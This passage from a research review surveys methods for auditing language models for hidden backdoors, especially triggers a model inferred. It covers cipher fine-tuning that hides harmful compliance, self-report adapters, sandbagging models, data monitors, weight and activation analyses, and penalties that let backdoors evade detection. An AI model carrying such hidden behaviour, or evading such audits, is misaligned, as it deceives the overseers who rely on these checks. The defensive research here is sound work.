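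Another experiment tested whether the adapter could help a model report a general aim behind many behaviours. The model had 52 known habits from learning to exploit the flaws of an automated scoring system. It reported 16 of them with the adapter and two without it. One of the 16 was a habit the model had developed by generalising. But the model never reported that it was trying to get high scores. An inferred trigger also follows from a general rule, so a report that lists habits without the rule would not lead an auditor to the trigger.

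### The cipher that no report named

The nine cipher models provide the strongest evidence that such reports can omit the cue. Shenoy and colleagues imitated a customer who misuses a company's fine-tuning service. They used 20,000 harmless examples to teach each model a cipher, then trained it on 317 harmful requests with harmful answers, all encrypted. Each model behaves normally in plain text but complies with harmful requests in the cipher. Someone inspecting the training data would see only harmless examples and unreadable text.

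With the adapter attached, between 7% and 28% of each model's answers described the hidden compliance. Another language model condensed the answers into a list of five guesses, and the list contained the right behaviour in 57.8% of attempts. For seven of the nine models, at least one list contained the right behaviour. None of the reports named the cipher. The researchers attribute this to the ciphers' names having appeared only in users' messages.

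Most triggers are also in the user's message or the system prompt, so this explanation implies that trained reports will tend to reveal the payload but miss the trigger. The explanation may be incomplete, because the models never mentioned encryption either, even though they had practised writing encrypted replies. The adapter had not been trained on any model that used a cipher, so it may not have learned how to describe one. Training an adapter on a few cipher models and testing it on others would help to separate the two explanations.

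An inferred trigger appears in neither the users' messages nor the replies in the training data. An auditor could reasonably expect the diplomat model to report, at most, that it lies to foreign governments. That would still be useful, because an auditor who knows the payload needs far fewer prompts to find the trigger.

### An adapter trained on one model's own data

Kutsyk and Zieliński found that introspection adapters worked very well on some models and not at all on others, with no obvious pattern. They instead train a separate adapter for each suspect model, called the Stabilized Adapter for self-Report (SAR), using that model and its fine-tuning data. SAR is meant to keep the model's internal state close to the one associated with its learned behaviour while the model answers, so that the model doesn't fall back on an assistant's stock claims.

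Training minimises a sum of three parts:

L = L_CE + λ_A × L_A + λ_S × L_S

**L_CE** keeps the model answering in ordinary English. It is the usual loss for predicting text, applied to 37 general questions with half-written answers such as "One tendency worth checking is that every so often I". None of them mentions a particular behaviour.

**L_A** pulls the model's internal state towards the learned behaviour:

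L_A = average over layers of max(0, η − cos(h, v))

Here h is the internal state while the model answers. The direction v is the average state on up to 500 fine-tuning prompts minus the average state on ordinary prompts. The cosine is 1 when h and v point in the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated. With the target η set to 0.2, a cosine of 0.05 adds a penalty of 0.15, and a cosine of 0.2 or more adds none.

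**L_S** stops the model from performing the behaviour when it should be describing it:

L_S = average over layers of max(0, τ − cos(h, s))

The direction s separates talking about something from doing it. Kutsyk and Zieliński derived it from 168 pairs of answers, such as one that mentions Spanish culture in English and one that makes the same points in Spanish. The threshold τ varies by layer. The weight λ_A is 1 and λ_S is 10.

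In tests on a French-switching model, removing any of the three parts greatly reduced the number of correct reports, and replacing v with a random direction reduced it to zero. Without L_CE, 498 of 500 answers were in French. This counted as a failure, but a real auditor might welcome it because it reveals the payload without the trigger.

The main comparison used eight fine-tuned Qwen models, seven with a hidden behaviour and one control. The hit rate is the share of the 100 general questions for which at least one of a model's five answers described the right behaviour. SAR's hit rate averaged 0.66 and the introspection adapter's averaged 0.39. SAR stayed above 0.10 on every model, while the introspection adapter fell below 0.10 on three.

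The introspection adapter's results were hard to predict. Its hit rate was 1.00 for a model that inserts French phrases into English replies and 0.00 for one that switches to French completely. Retraining the phrase-inserting model with different LoRA settings lowered the hit rate from 1.00 to 0.10.

An AI judge also counted hallucinated reports, meaning specific claims about a behaviour the model did not have. These made up 59% of the introspection adapter's answers and 29% of SAR's. In a check with six other raters, the introspection adapter hallucinated only 1.3 to 1.7 times as often as SAR.

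Since SAR uses the fine-tuning data, it might only be summarising that data. To test this, Kutsyk and Zieliński used the same recipe to train adapters for five stages of the French-switching model's training. The hit rate was at most 0.08 while the model had barely learned the behaviour, and rose above 0.50 once the model had learned it. The reports therefore depended on what the model had learned, at least for this behaviour.

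SAR also got the Qwen copy of the poisonous-fish model to describe its harmful advice, which the model had never done without an adapter. After the raters' corrections, an estimated 77% of SAR's answers described the harmful behaviour, compared with 10% for the introspection adapter. One of SAR's reports included the phrase "adding a dash of danger to my replies", which describes the behaviour but doesn't mention the sea, the cue an auditor would need.

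None of the scores depended on whether a report identified the trigger correctly. Kutsyk and Zieliński warn that reports from both methods often describe the right behaviour but give a made-up trigger, such as "when the user greets me in Spanish". An auditor who tried Spanish greetings on the model that switches to French would see nothing unusual and might wrongly dismiss the whole report.

### The model trained on German cities

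The clearest evidence on whether a trained report can reveal something absent from the data comes from a Qwen model that learned to answer numbers with former German cities and began to bring up German nationalism. Kutsyk and Zieliński trained it on 332 examples, none of which contained nationalist text, following the recipe from the December 2025 paper on inductive backdoors.

The researchers checked for the new behaviour by collecting five answers to each of ten broad prompts and counting words from five lists. Nazi terms such as "Wehrmacht" counted most, while old city names and German words counted less. The version they chose to audit scored about twice as high as the best version trained with other LoRA settings, which produced no Nazi-like answers. The measure is crude, since a neutral remark about the Second World War would also raise the score, and it does not show how often the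 model expressed nationalist views.

The model never reported this behaviour without an adapter, but it sometimes did with either adapter. The AI judge also separated broad reports, which describe the general behaviour, from narrow ones, which only mention details such as the city names.

| Measure | Introspection adapter | SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with at least one correct report, out of 100 | 33 | 13 |
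| Broad correct reports, out of 500 answers | 37 | 13 |
| Broad correct reports after the raters' correction | About 4 | About 11 |
| Share of all answers that report the behaviour | 9% | 3% |
| The same share after the raters' correction | 15% | 40% |

Four people, including the paper's first author, and two AI models made the corrections by judging samples of the answers without knowing which method had produced them. They confirmed 3 of 25 reports from the introspection adapter as broad, compared with 11 of 13 from SAR. Scaling the judge's counts of 37 and 13 by these shares gives about 4 for the adapter and 11 for SAR, which reverses their ranking.

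The corrected figures rest on very few answers. The sample contained at most 12 reports on this model that the judge had called broad, so the counts of 25 and 13 appear to be individual votes. The estimate of 40% extrapolates from about seven answers for each of the judge's verdicts. Both adapters probably produced some true reports, but the data don't reliably show how often they did or which adapter was better.

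In the published examples, the models describe a behaviour but not the cue that triggers it. In an example from the introspection adapter, the model predicted that it would play a Prussian officer inspecting a parade. In one from SAR, the model reported that it might insert phrases like "the third Reich" where they did not belong.

There may have been no cue for the model to name, since the training data had no contrasting examples and the model's internal state showed signs of German content even on ordinary prompts. Because of those signs, Kutsyk and Zieliński had to calculate SAR's ordinary-prompt average from the original model. Subtracting the fine-tuned model's average would have removed part of the behaviour they were looking for.

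The experiment therefore provides some evidence that a trained report can reveal a payload absent from the data, but no evidence about whether it can reveal a trigger absent from the data. For the diplomat model, SAR would derive its direction from polite letters. Those letters might also convey the rest of the diplomat's character, as the city names apparently conveyed nationalism. The model might then report that it can deceive, but nothing in the letters would make it particularly likely to mention 1940.

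### Changes that nobody planted

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the fine-tuning data to produce a particular behaviour. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, instead studied the side effects of fine-tuning. They downloaded 213 fine-tuned versions of a Qwen model and a Gemma model from a public hub, which other people had made for purposes often unrelated to safety. They compared each version with its original on 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as fraud and cyberattacks, and recorded whether it had become safer or riskier in each category.

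They then trained adapters to report these changes. Their design processes the original model's signal separately from the change made by fine-tuning, while a standard introspection adapter adds its output to the sum of the two. The most demanding test used models and categories that were not used to train the adapters. The table gives the average of several accuracy measures.

| Method | Average score on new models and new categories |
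|---|---|
| Asking the fine-tuned model without an adapter | 14.9 |
| Random guessing | 25.6 |
| Always giving the most common answer | 33.7 |
| Standard introspection adapter | 35.3 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal state | 36.8 |
| Adapter that processes the change separately | 41.3 |

The untrained models' answers about side effects were less accurate than chance. The best adapter clearly beat the standard one but was only modestly better than a fixed answer. When the task was just to say whether a model had become safer, riskier or neither, the best adapter was right 56.3% of the time for Qwen and 51.9% for Gemma, compared with 48.4% and 51.0% for always giving the most common answer.

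These results matter for accidental backdoors, which also have no planted behaviour to check a report against. But Yoshida and colleagues asked about one named category at a time and did not ask what triggered a change. A model that becomes riskier only in conversations about the sea could show almost no change on their 1,523 requests, so even a perfect report of the average would not reveal the backdoor.

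### What a confident report is worth

Shenoy and colleagues attached an adapter to two models that the UK AI Security Institute had trained to hide their abilities. With the adapter, the models reported that they gave wrong answers on purpose unless the user supplied a password. The models did underperform on purpose, but the reports got the details wrong. Some of the models used to train the adapter had answered correctly only with a password, and the adapter apparently reused that pattern.

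The adapter reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of its answers about these two models, and falsely reported it in 15.8% of its answers about other misaligned models. If these percentages are the chances that a single answer reports it, and one model in 20 really underperforms on purpose, then among 1,000 models the adapter would report it for about 17 of the 50 that do and about 150 of the 950 that don't. One such report would therefore raise an auditor's estimate that a model is deliberately underperforming from 5% to only about 10%.

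Asking again does not necessarily help, because the errors come from the adapter and recur whenever the auditor uses it. On two of the models that Kutsyk and Zieliński tested, at least 99% of the introspection adapter's answers confidently described a wrong behaviour.

An adapter's reports also depend on which models it was trained on. Shenoy and colleagues found that adding models with harmless roles, such as a careful medical expert, to the adapter's training cut the rate of correct reports on misaligned AuditBench models from 40.5% to 25.6%. In one list of guesses about a cipher model, the first guess was a common hallucination, that the model played down medical emergencies, and the second was the correct behaviour.

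An auditor can find many of these recurring errors by running the same adapter on models known to lack the behaviour. If the claim about medical emergencies appears for those models too, it is weak evidence about the suspect model. Shenoy and colleagues had no suitable harmless models for this comparison in the underperformance test, and they list this as a reason for caution.

Vague reports are a separate problem because an auditor cannot test them. Kutsyk and Zieliński tried split personality training, which adds a second "honest" persona that reviews the model's answers. On the French-switching model, the AI judge marked the persona's reports correct for 44 of the 100 questions, but none of those reports mentioned French. The only finding in one review was that the model had "developed hidden behavioral patterns", which an auditor could say of almost any model.

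The auditor can test a specific report by prompting the model. Suppose the diplomat model reports that it lies to foreign governments when someone writes to it in French. The auditor asks for 20 letters in French and 20 in English, and all of them are honest. This counts strongly against French as the trigger, but much less strongly against the lying, because reports often combine a real behaviour with an invented cue. The auditor could then ask for two letters dated in each of 100 years, and would probably find the lies in those dated 1940. The half-right report would have led to the trigger after 240 prompts in total. If the model invented the lying too, those prompts would be wasted, but 240 is few prompts for a serious audit.

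Yes-or-no questions might shorten the search. Shenoy and colleagues trained one adapter partly on questions about whether a model had a given behaviour, and it answered more than 90% of them correctly. If the same accuracy carried over to triggers, an auditor could ask about each of 100 years and get about ten false positives along with the right one. Testing each of those 11 years twice would take 22 prompts, instead of 200 for all 100 years. However, the questions so far have been about behaviours, and the adapter might do no better than chance on a trigger the model has inferred.

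An auditor with access to the weights may also be able to check whether a report draws on the same information as the behaviour it describes. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes models trained to make choices for fictional characters according to hidden preferences. After enough training, some could report those preferences accurately without having been trained to describe themselves. In these models, the parts that influenced the choices and the parts that influenced the reports overlapped more than in models whose reports were wrong. A similar comparison might help separate real reports of a trigger from invented ones, but the auditor would probably have to observe the model while it was showing the payload, and would therefore already need the trigger.

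## What training data and model internals add

Black-box auditing fails mainly because none of the prompts contain the trigger. Access to the training data, weights or activations can help, since a backdoor can leave traces there too. But most of the traces researchers have used come from training examples that contained the trigger, so this access helps less when the trigger was absent from the training data and the model inferred it.

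### Rating training examples one at a time

The simplest use of training data is to have another model read it. Lamerton and Roger tried this on the data used to train their secretly loyal models, where both the trigger and the payload appeared. They randomly sampled 100 conversations from each mixture of poisoned and ordinary data and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning each one was from 1 to 5. They checked how many conversations with the top rating were poisoned.

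| Poisoned share of the data | Poisoned conversations expected in the sample | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | About 12 | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| 6.25% | About 6 | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 3.125% | About 3 | 3 | 1 | 33% |

Lamerton and Roger point out that a single flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation. The auditor would also learn from it which politician the model favours and what kind of user activates the loyalty, facts that their black-box auditors could not discover.

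Precision fell because the poisoned conversations became rarer while the monitor kept giving its top rating to two harmless conversations per sample. The counts are small, but if the same rates held when 0.1% of the data was poisoned, only about one in 50 flagged conversations would be poisoned.

The monitor succeeds because the assistant encourages an extremist in each poisoned conversation, so each one looks bad by itself. In the invented diplomat example, even an excellent rater that sees one letter at a time would give every letter the lowest rating, because the danger lies in what the letters imply together. Lamerton and Roger warn that attackers could craft data to evade this kind of monitoring entirely, and cite the December 2025 paper on inductive backdoors as one reason.

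### Reading the data as a whole

An auditor who reads the letters together can notice that their dates run from 1925 to 1938. The auditor can then ask the model for two letters dated in each of the years just outside that range, say 1915 to 1924 and 1939 to 1948. This takes 40 prompts instead of the 200 needed to sweep a century, and still covers 1940. More importantly, the auditor now knows to ask for diplomatic letters and to vary the year.

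Any dataset has many gaps, and most are unrelated to a backdoor. The diplomat may also never write to Asia, mention a telephone or fill more than two pages. Trying 20 missing values for each of six such attributes, twice each, would still take only 240 prompts, but these would cover only triggers that consist of a single missing value. The auditor also has to notice first that the letters form a group, which is harder when they are a small part of a large training set.

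A language model could help choose among the gaps. An auditor could show it a few hundred letters and ask who wrote them and in what circumstances that person would behave differently. The backdoor exists because one model drew this inference from the letters, so another might too.

Nobody appears to have tested whether an auditor can find an inferred trigger this way. The closest evidence concerns side effects that have no trigger. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes 6,575 small datasets built to look like ordinary training data but change a model's behaviour in some unrelated way, such as making it resist shutdown. The researchers searched automatically for datasets that produced the behaviour in a small Qwen model, read naturally to one AI judge and misled other AI judges that tried to predict the effect. The paper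 cites a practical example, an ordinary-looking business-skills dataset that made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest.

Machine-learning researchers who read 64 of the datasets predicted the side effect correctly in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for random guessing. A leading language model reached 86% on the same datasets. If each answer was either known or a random guess, about 26% of the researchers' answers and 72% of the model's were known. These figures are weak evidence about ordinary training data, because the search favoured datasets that are hard to predict, but they show that a model can sometimes predict a dataset's side effect when people can't.

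Finding a trigger would be harder than the test Ye and colleagues set. Their auditors had to recognise a behaviour, whereas an auditor of the diplomat model would have to name both a behaviour and the year that triggers it, without a list of options.

An auditor can also use a model's internal state to summarise a dataset. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, studied harmless-looking data that gave models a preference for pandas, New York City, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o detected any of these biases in the data. The researchers then averaged the original model's internal state over the training examples and added the average to its state while it answered a test question:

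new state = ordinary state + α × average state on the training data

Here α sets the strength of the addition. The method simulates some of the effect of training without changing any weights. Much like the self-report adapter SAR, it starts from an average over the training data. Fine-tuning raised one Qwen model's preference for pandas from 13.4% to 30.0%, and the method predicted 25.8%. For Reagan it predicted 22.0%, but the true figure was 98.4%. For New York it predicted a rise from 75.8% to 83.0%, but the preference fell to 3.4%. The researchers reported the best result over a range of α values, and an auditor could not identify that result without knowing the answer.

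Wang and colleagues did not test triggers. An auditor who had the diplomat's letters could add their average internal representation to the original model's internal state and ask it for a letter dated 1940. The auditor would not need to train the model, but would still have to think of trying 1940.

An auditor who has the model but not the data may be able to recover some of the data by making the model repeat it, but the recovered examples can be a skewed sample. In the self-feeding experiments by Hasan and Hossain, requests about data breaches made up 1.2% of the training examples that contained a trigger but 3 of the 23 triggers (13%) the models generated. If the diplomat model reproduced letters from only some years, the auditor could not tell which of the missing years were also missing from the training data.

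### Training the model further to see what it learns easily

Another approach is to test how readily a model learns a bad behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden context only has to extend it to other contexts, so it should need less training than a model that has to learn it from the beginning. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, turn this idea into an audit. They fine-tune the suspect on blatant examples of a behaviour but update only a small random share of the trainable parameters. They then compare the result with full fine-tuning:

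R = score after training a share of the parameters ÷ score after training all of them

The score measures how strongly the model's replies show the behaviour. If it is 60 after training 5% of the parameters and 80 after training all of them, R, the ratio of the two scores, is 0.75. A high R is a warning sign if a comparable clean model, or the same model trained on other behaviours, has a much lower R. If too few parameters are trained, no model learns anything, and if too many are, every model learns quickly. Training between 3% and 25% of the parameters usually worked best.

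Kane and colleagues first tested five Qwen models with 8 billion parameters, each of which had a bad habit such as leaving out obvious dangers. The habit appeared only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the replies. The training data expressed this trigger in eight different ways, so the models memorised its meaning rather than one particular wording. Ten prompting attacks drew out the habits no more often from these models than from clean controls. After the researchers fine-tuned 5% of the parameters on 450 examples that did not mention oversight, all five models showed their habit more strongly than the controls did.

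The researchers also applied the method to a behaviour nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it cannot. The model showed no sign of this on their ordinary test prompts, and earlier researchers had needed a large automated search to find prompts that caused it. After training on 5% of the parameters, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which the earlier search had found. Outsiders cannot tell whether the cues for the false claims were in Qwen's training data, so this may or may not be an inferred trigger.

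The auditor has to suspect the behaviour before testing for it, but the guess need not be exact. For example, an *AuditBench* model trained to be sceptical of AI legislation stood out from the original model after training on replies that dismissed safety checks and urged companies to release powerful models quickly. Six other *AuditBench* models also stood out, but Kane and colleagues had selected all seven partly because their behaviour was clear. They have not measured how often the method raises false alarms or misses a behaviour.

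Limited-parameter fine-tuning never uses the trigger, so in principle it could work just as well for an inferred trigger. An auditor could train the diplomat model and its original on undated letters that lie to foreign governments, and see which learns faster. The diplomat model might learn faster because it was already trained to write diplomatic letters. To check, the auditor could also train both models on letters with a harmless oddity, such as rhyming. If the diplomat model learned much faster only on the lying letters, the auditor would have evidence of the payload, but would still have to search for the year that triggers it.

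### Training a clean copy to imitate the suspect

*Activation-matched fine-tuning* needs more access but no guess about the payload. As *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes it, the auditor takes a public model believed to be clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect's internal state on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The auditor then runs both models on other prompts and measures how far apart they are:

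s(x) = sum over layers of (1 − cos(copy's state, suspect's state))

If the two states point in the same direction at every layer, s is 0. The copy has learned to imitate the suspect on ordinary prompts, so s should be small on those prompts. s should be larger when a prompt sets off a process in the suspect that the ordinary prompts never revealed.

For the model whose trigger is obsession with Harry Potter, the researchers ranked 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on a different subject. The group about Harry Potter in general scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and the group expressing obsession with another fictional franchise scored 2.7 above. Neither group sets off the payload, so an auditor reading the replies would have noticed nothing. But an auditor who saw both groups near the top of the ranking could combine them and guess the trigger.

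The method therefore often finds prompts close in meaning to a trigger, but a person must still find the trigger itself. The researchers had deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, so a general collection might give weaker hints. An arbitrary string has no related meanings, so the method offers little help with such triggers unless the test prompts contain the string. The signal was also weak for political censorship in two Chinese models, which the researchers had not trained.

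The Harry Potter backdoor was hard to hide from this method. When the researchers added a penalty that pulled the suspect model's internal state towards the clean model's, even the weakest penalty cut the backdoor's activation rate from 100% to between 43% and 48%. The Harry Potter group fell from first place to 9th or 31st, depending on which prompts the penalty covered.

The researchers planted only triggers that were in the training data, but the method does not look for memorised examples. It may still be weak against an inferred trigger, because it relies on the copy not learning the hidden behaviour from the ordinary prompts. The diplomat model became hostile after training on letters that did not teach hostility. If the auditor included such letters among the matching prompts, the copy might learn the same character and also turn hostile in 1940, leaving no difference between the models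 to detect. If the auditor left the letters out, polite diplomatic letters would probably stand out as much as hostile ones. The auditor would then know to investigate diplomatic letters and could vary the year.

### Recovering a meaning from activations

Qin, Hua and colleagues tried in 2025 to work backwards from a known payload to a semantic trigger. They used versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Their best method searches for a steering vector, a direction that makes the model produce the payload when added to its internal state on harmless prompts. It builds the vector from as few entries as possible in a dictionary of features, each of which has a label such as "astrological signs". The search minimises

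L(v) = −log p(payload | harmless prompt, steering by v) + λ × (sum of the sizes of v's entries)

The first term rewards vectors that produce the payload, and the second keeps the number of features small. If adding a fruit feature makes the model refuse to answer, fruit may be the trigger.

This worked on three toy backdoors, all triggered by memorised meanings. One model refused to answer whenever a prompt involved fruit. Another gave a fixed reply only when a prompt involved both fruit and snow sports, and the method recovered both topics. For the third, Hua chose the trigger and told Qin only the reply. Qin obtained a list of features, tested prompts that combined them and correctly identified the trigger as astrology combined with prophetic language. The fixed replies made the task easier because they contained clues to the trigger's subject, although the shortened reply "I won't answer"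 was enough to find the fruit trigger.

The method failed in more realistic settings. Qin and colleagues trained one model on documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. They then looked for a feature related to peanuts, starting from the model's warnings about bananas. They found vectors that produced the warnings, but none had a recognisable connection to peanuts. They suggest that either their methods are not robust enough or realistic mechanisms are harder to reverse.

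They also tested a Llama model without fine-tuning, trying to recover Mars from the answer "Phobos and Deimos", the names of its moons. Their best method did not find it, and a simpler one listed a Mars-related feature among the top ten at only one of three layers. This failure matters for inferred triggers, because the diplomat model's link between 1940 and war would also come from pre-training. The method could still find a war feature in principle, since it examines everything the model knows, not just what fine-tuning taught it. But features for deception or for playing a villain might make the model lie just as well, and the auditor would have to test them all.

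### Reading a trigger from the weights

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovers part of a trigger without running the suspect or knowing the payload. The method subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect's and measures how strongly the change, ΔW, acts on each token k in the vocabulary:

σ(k) = average size of ΔW × x(k)

Here x(k) is the original model's internal representation of the token. The raw scores are nearly useless, because fine-tuning affects some tokens strongly whatever the data. Khilar therefore compares each token with its usual score in clean fine-tuned models:

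z(k) = (σ(k) − usual σ(k)) ÷ usual variation of σ(k)

A token's z is the difference between its score and its usual score, divided by how much that score usually varies. A token that scores 9 when its usual score is 3 and usually varies by 0.5 has a z of 12. A token that scores 20 when its usual score is 19 and usually varies by 2 has a z of only 0.5. In one test, the trigger "Quartz ledger:" made the model agree with a user's wrong answers, and the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. In the main test, it ranked a piece of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors. The triggers were memorised strings that appeared in 12.5% of the training prompts, and the models had fewer than 500 million parameters.

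An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. Khilar added the trigger's score to the training loss as a penalty, so that the model learned the backdoor while the score stayed low. The method then failed on both backdoors tested, at every penalty strength. The backdoors still worked every time, and the models' accuracy on ordinary questions did not change. The trigger still ranked first in some individual parts of each model, so a longer list of candidates might have included it, probably with more false alarms. With an accidental backdoor, no attacker adds such a penalty, but the backdoor may not leave this kind of trace at all.

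Petrowitsch and colleagues explain where the trace comes from. For the matrices that read a model's internal state, training adds up corrections from every position in the training text:

ΔW = sum of g × hᵀ

Here h is the matrix's input at one position, and g is the correction that training made there. The change therefore consists entirely of internal states from training. The diplomat model's training text did not include 1940, so the change can respond to that year only as far as its representation resembles those of text that was included. The years from 1925 to 1938 would probably rank higher. The original model also already encoded that 1940 was a war year, and subtracting its weights removes that information from the comparison.

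Experiments by Petrowitsch and colleagues support the view that these matrices record the text a model was trained on. Their method ranked a trigger word first or second for four of six backdoored versions of a Qwen model, including one with classical music as its trigger. But it also ranked the trigger high in control models trained on the same prompts with normal answers. For the diplomat model, such a ranking would be most useful as a substitute for the training data, since it might reveal the years of the letters and so suggest which years to try next.

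The payload may be easier to identify than the trigger. One of the Qwen models mentioned whales when it saw a certain string and never on ordinary prompts, but comparing its word probabilities with the original model's on 1,000 ordinary texts ranked "whale" first. Retraining the model to keep whale words improbable on ordinary prompts pushed them below 8,000th place in this comparison. A method that analyses the weights still ranked "whale" first, but rearranging the model's hidden units, which leaves its behaviour unchanged, moved whale words to 101st place. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore recommend using both kinds of method. Neither has been tested on an inferred payload such as diplomatic lying, which has no single word to look for.

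### How the methods compare

None of the methods below has been tested on a trigger that researchers knew the model had inferred, so the fourth column is partly an inference from how each method works.

| Method | Access needed | Must the auditor know the payload? | Must the trigger have been in the training data? | Has any test used an inferred trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing by conversation | Text | No, but it helps | No, but a prompt has to contain it | No, the closest was a loyalty that spread to other politicians |
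| Self-feeding | Text | No, but the auditor has to recognise bad replies | Probably | No |
| Vocabulary sweep | Text | Yes | No, but it has to be on the list | No, only close variants of memorised triggers |
| Asking the model | Text | No, but it helps | Unknown | No |
| Task comparison | Word probabilities and the original model | No | No, but it has to be on the list | No |
| Haystack scanner | Weights and attention values | No | Yes | No |
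| Rewarding proposed triggers | Weights and the poisoned data | Yes | Probably, because the model has to propose it | No |
| Self-report adapters | Weights, and for SAR the training data | No | Unknown | No, though one model had an inferred payload |
| Rating training examples | Training data | No | Yes, in examples that look harmful | No |
| Reading the data as a whole | Training data, and the model to test guesses | No | No | No, only side effects without a trigger |
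| Limited-parameter fine-tuning | Permission to fine-tune part of the model | Yes, at least roughly | No, but the method does not return a trigger | No, though nobody had planted one of the behaviours |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | Activations and a clean model | No | No, but the test prompts have to come close to it | No |
| Steering vectors | Activations, gradients and a feature dictionary | Yes | No | No |
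| Reading triggers from weights | Weights, the original model and clean fine-tuned models | No | Probably | No |
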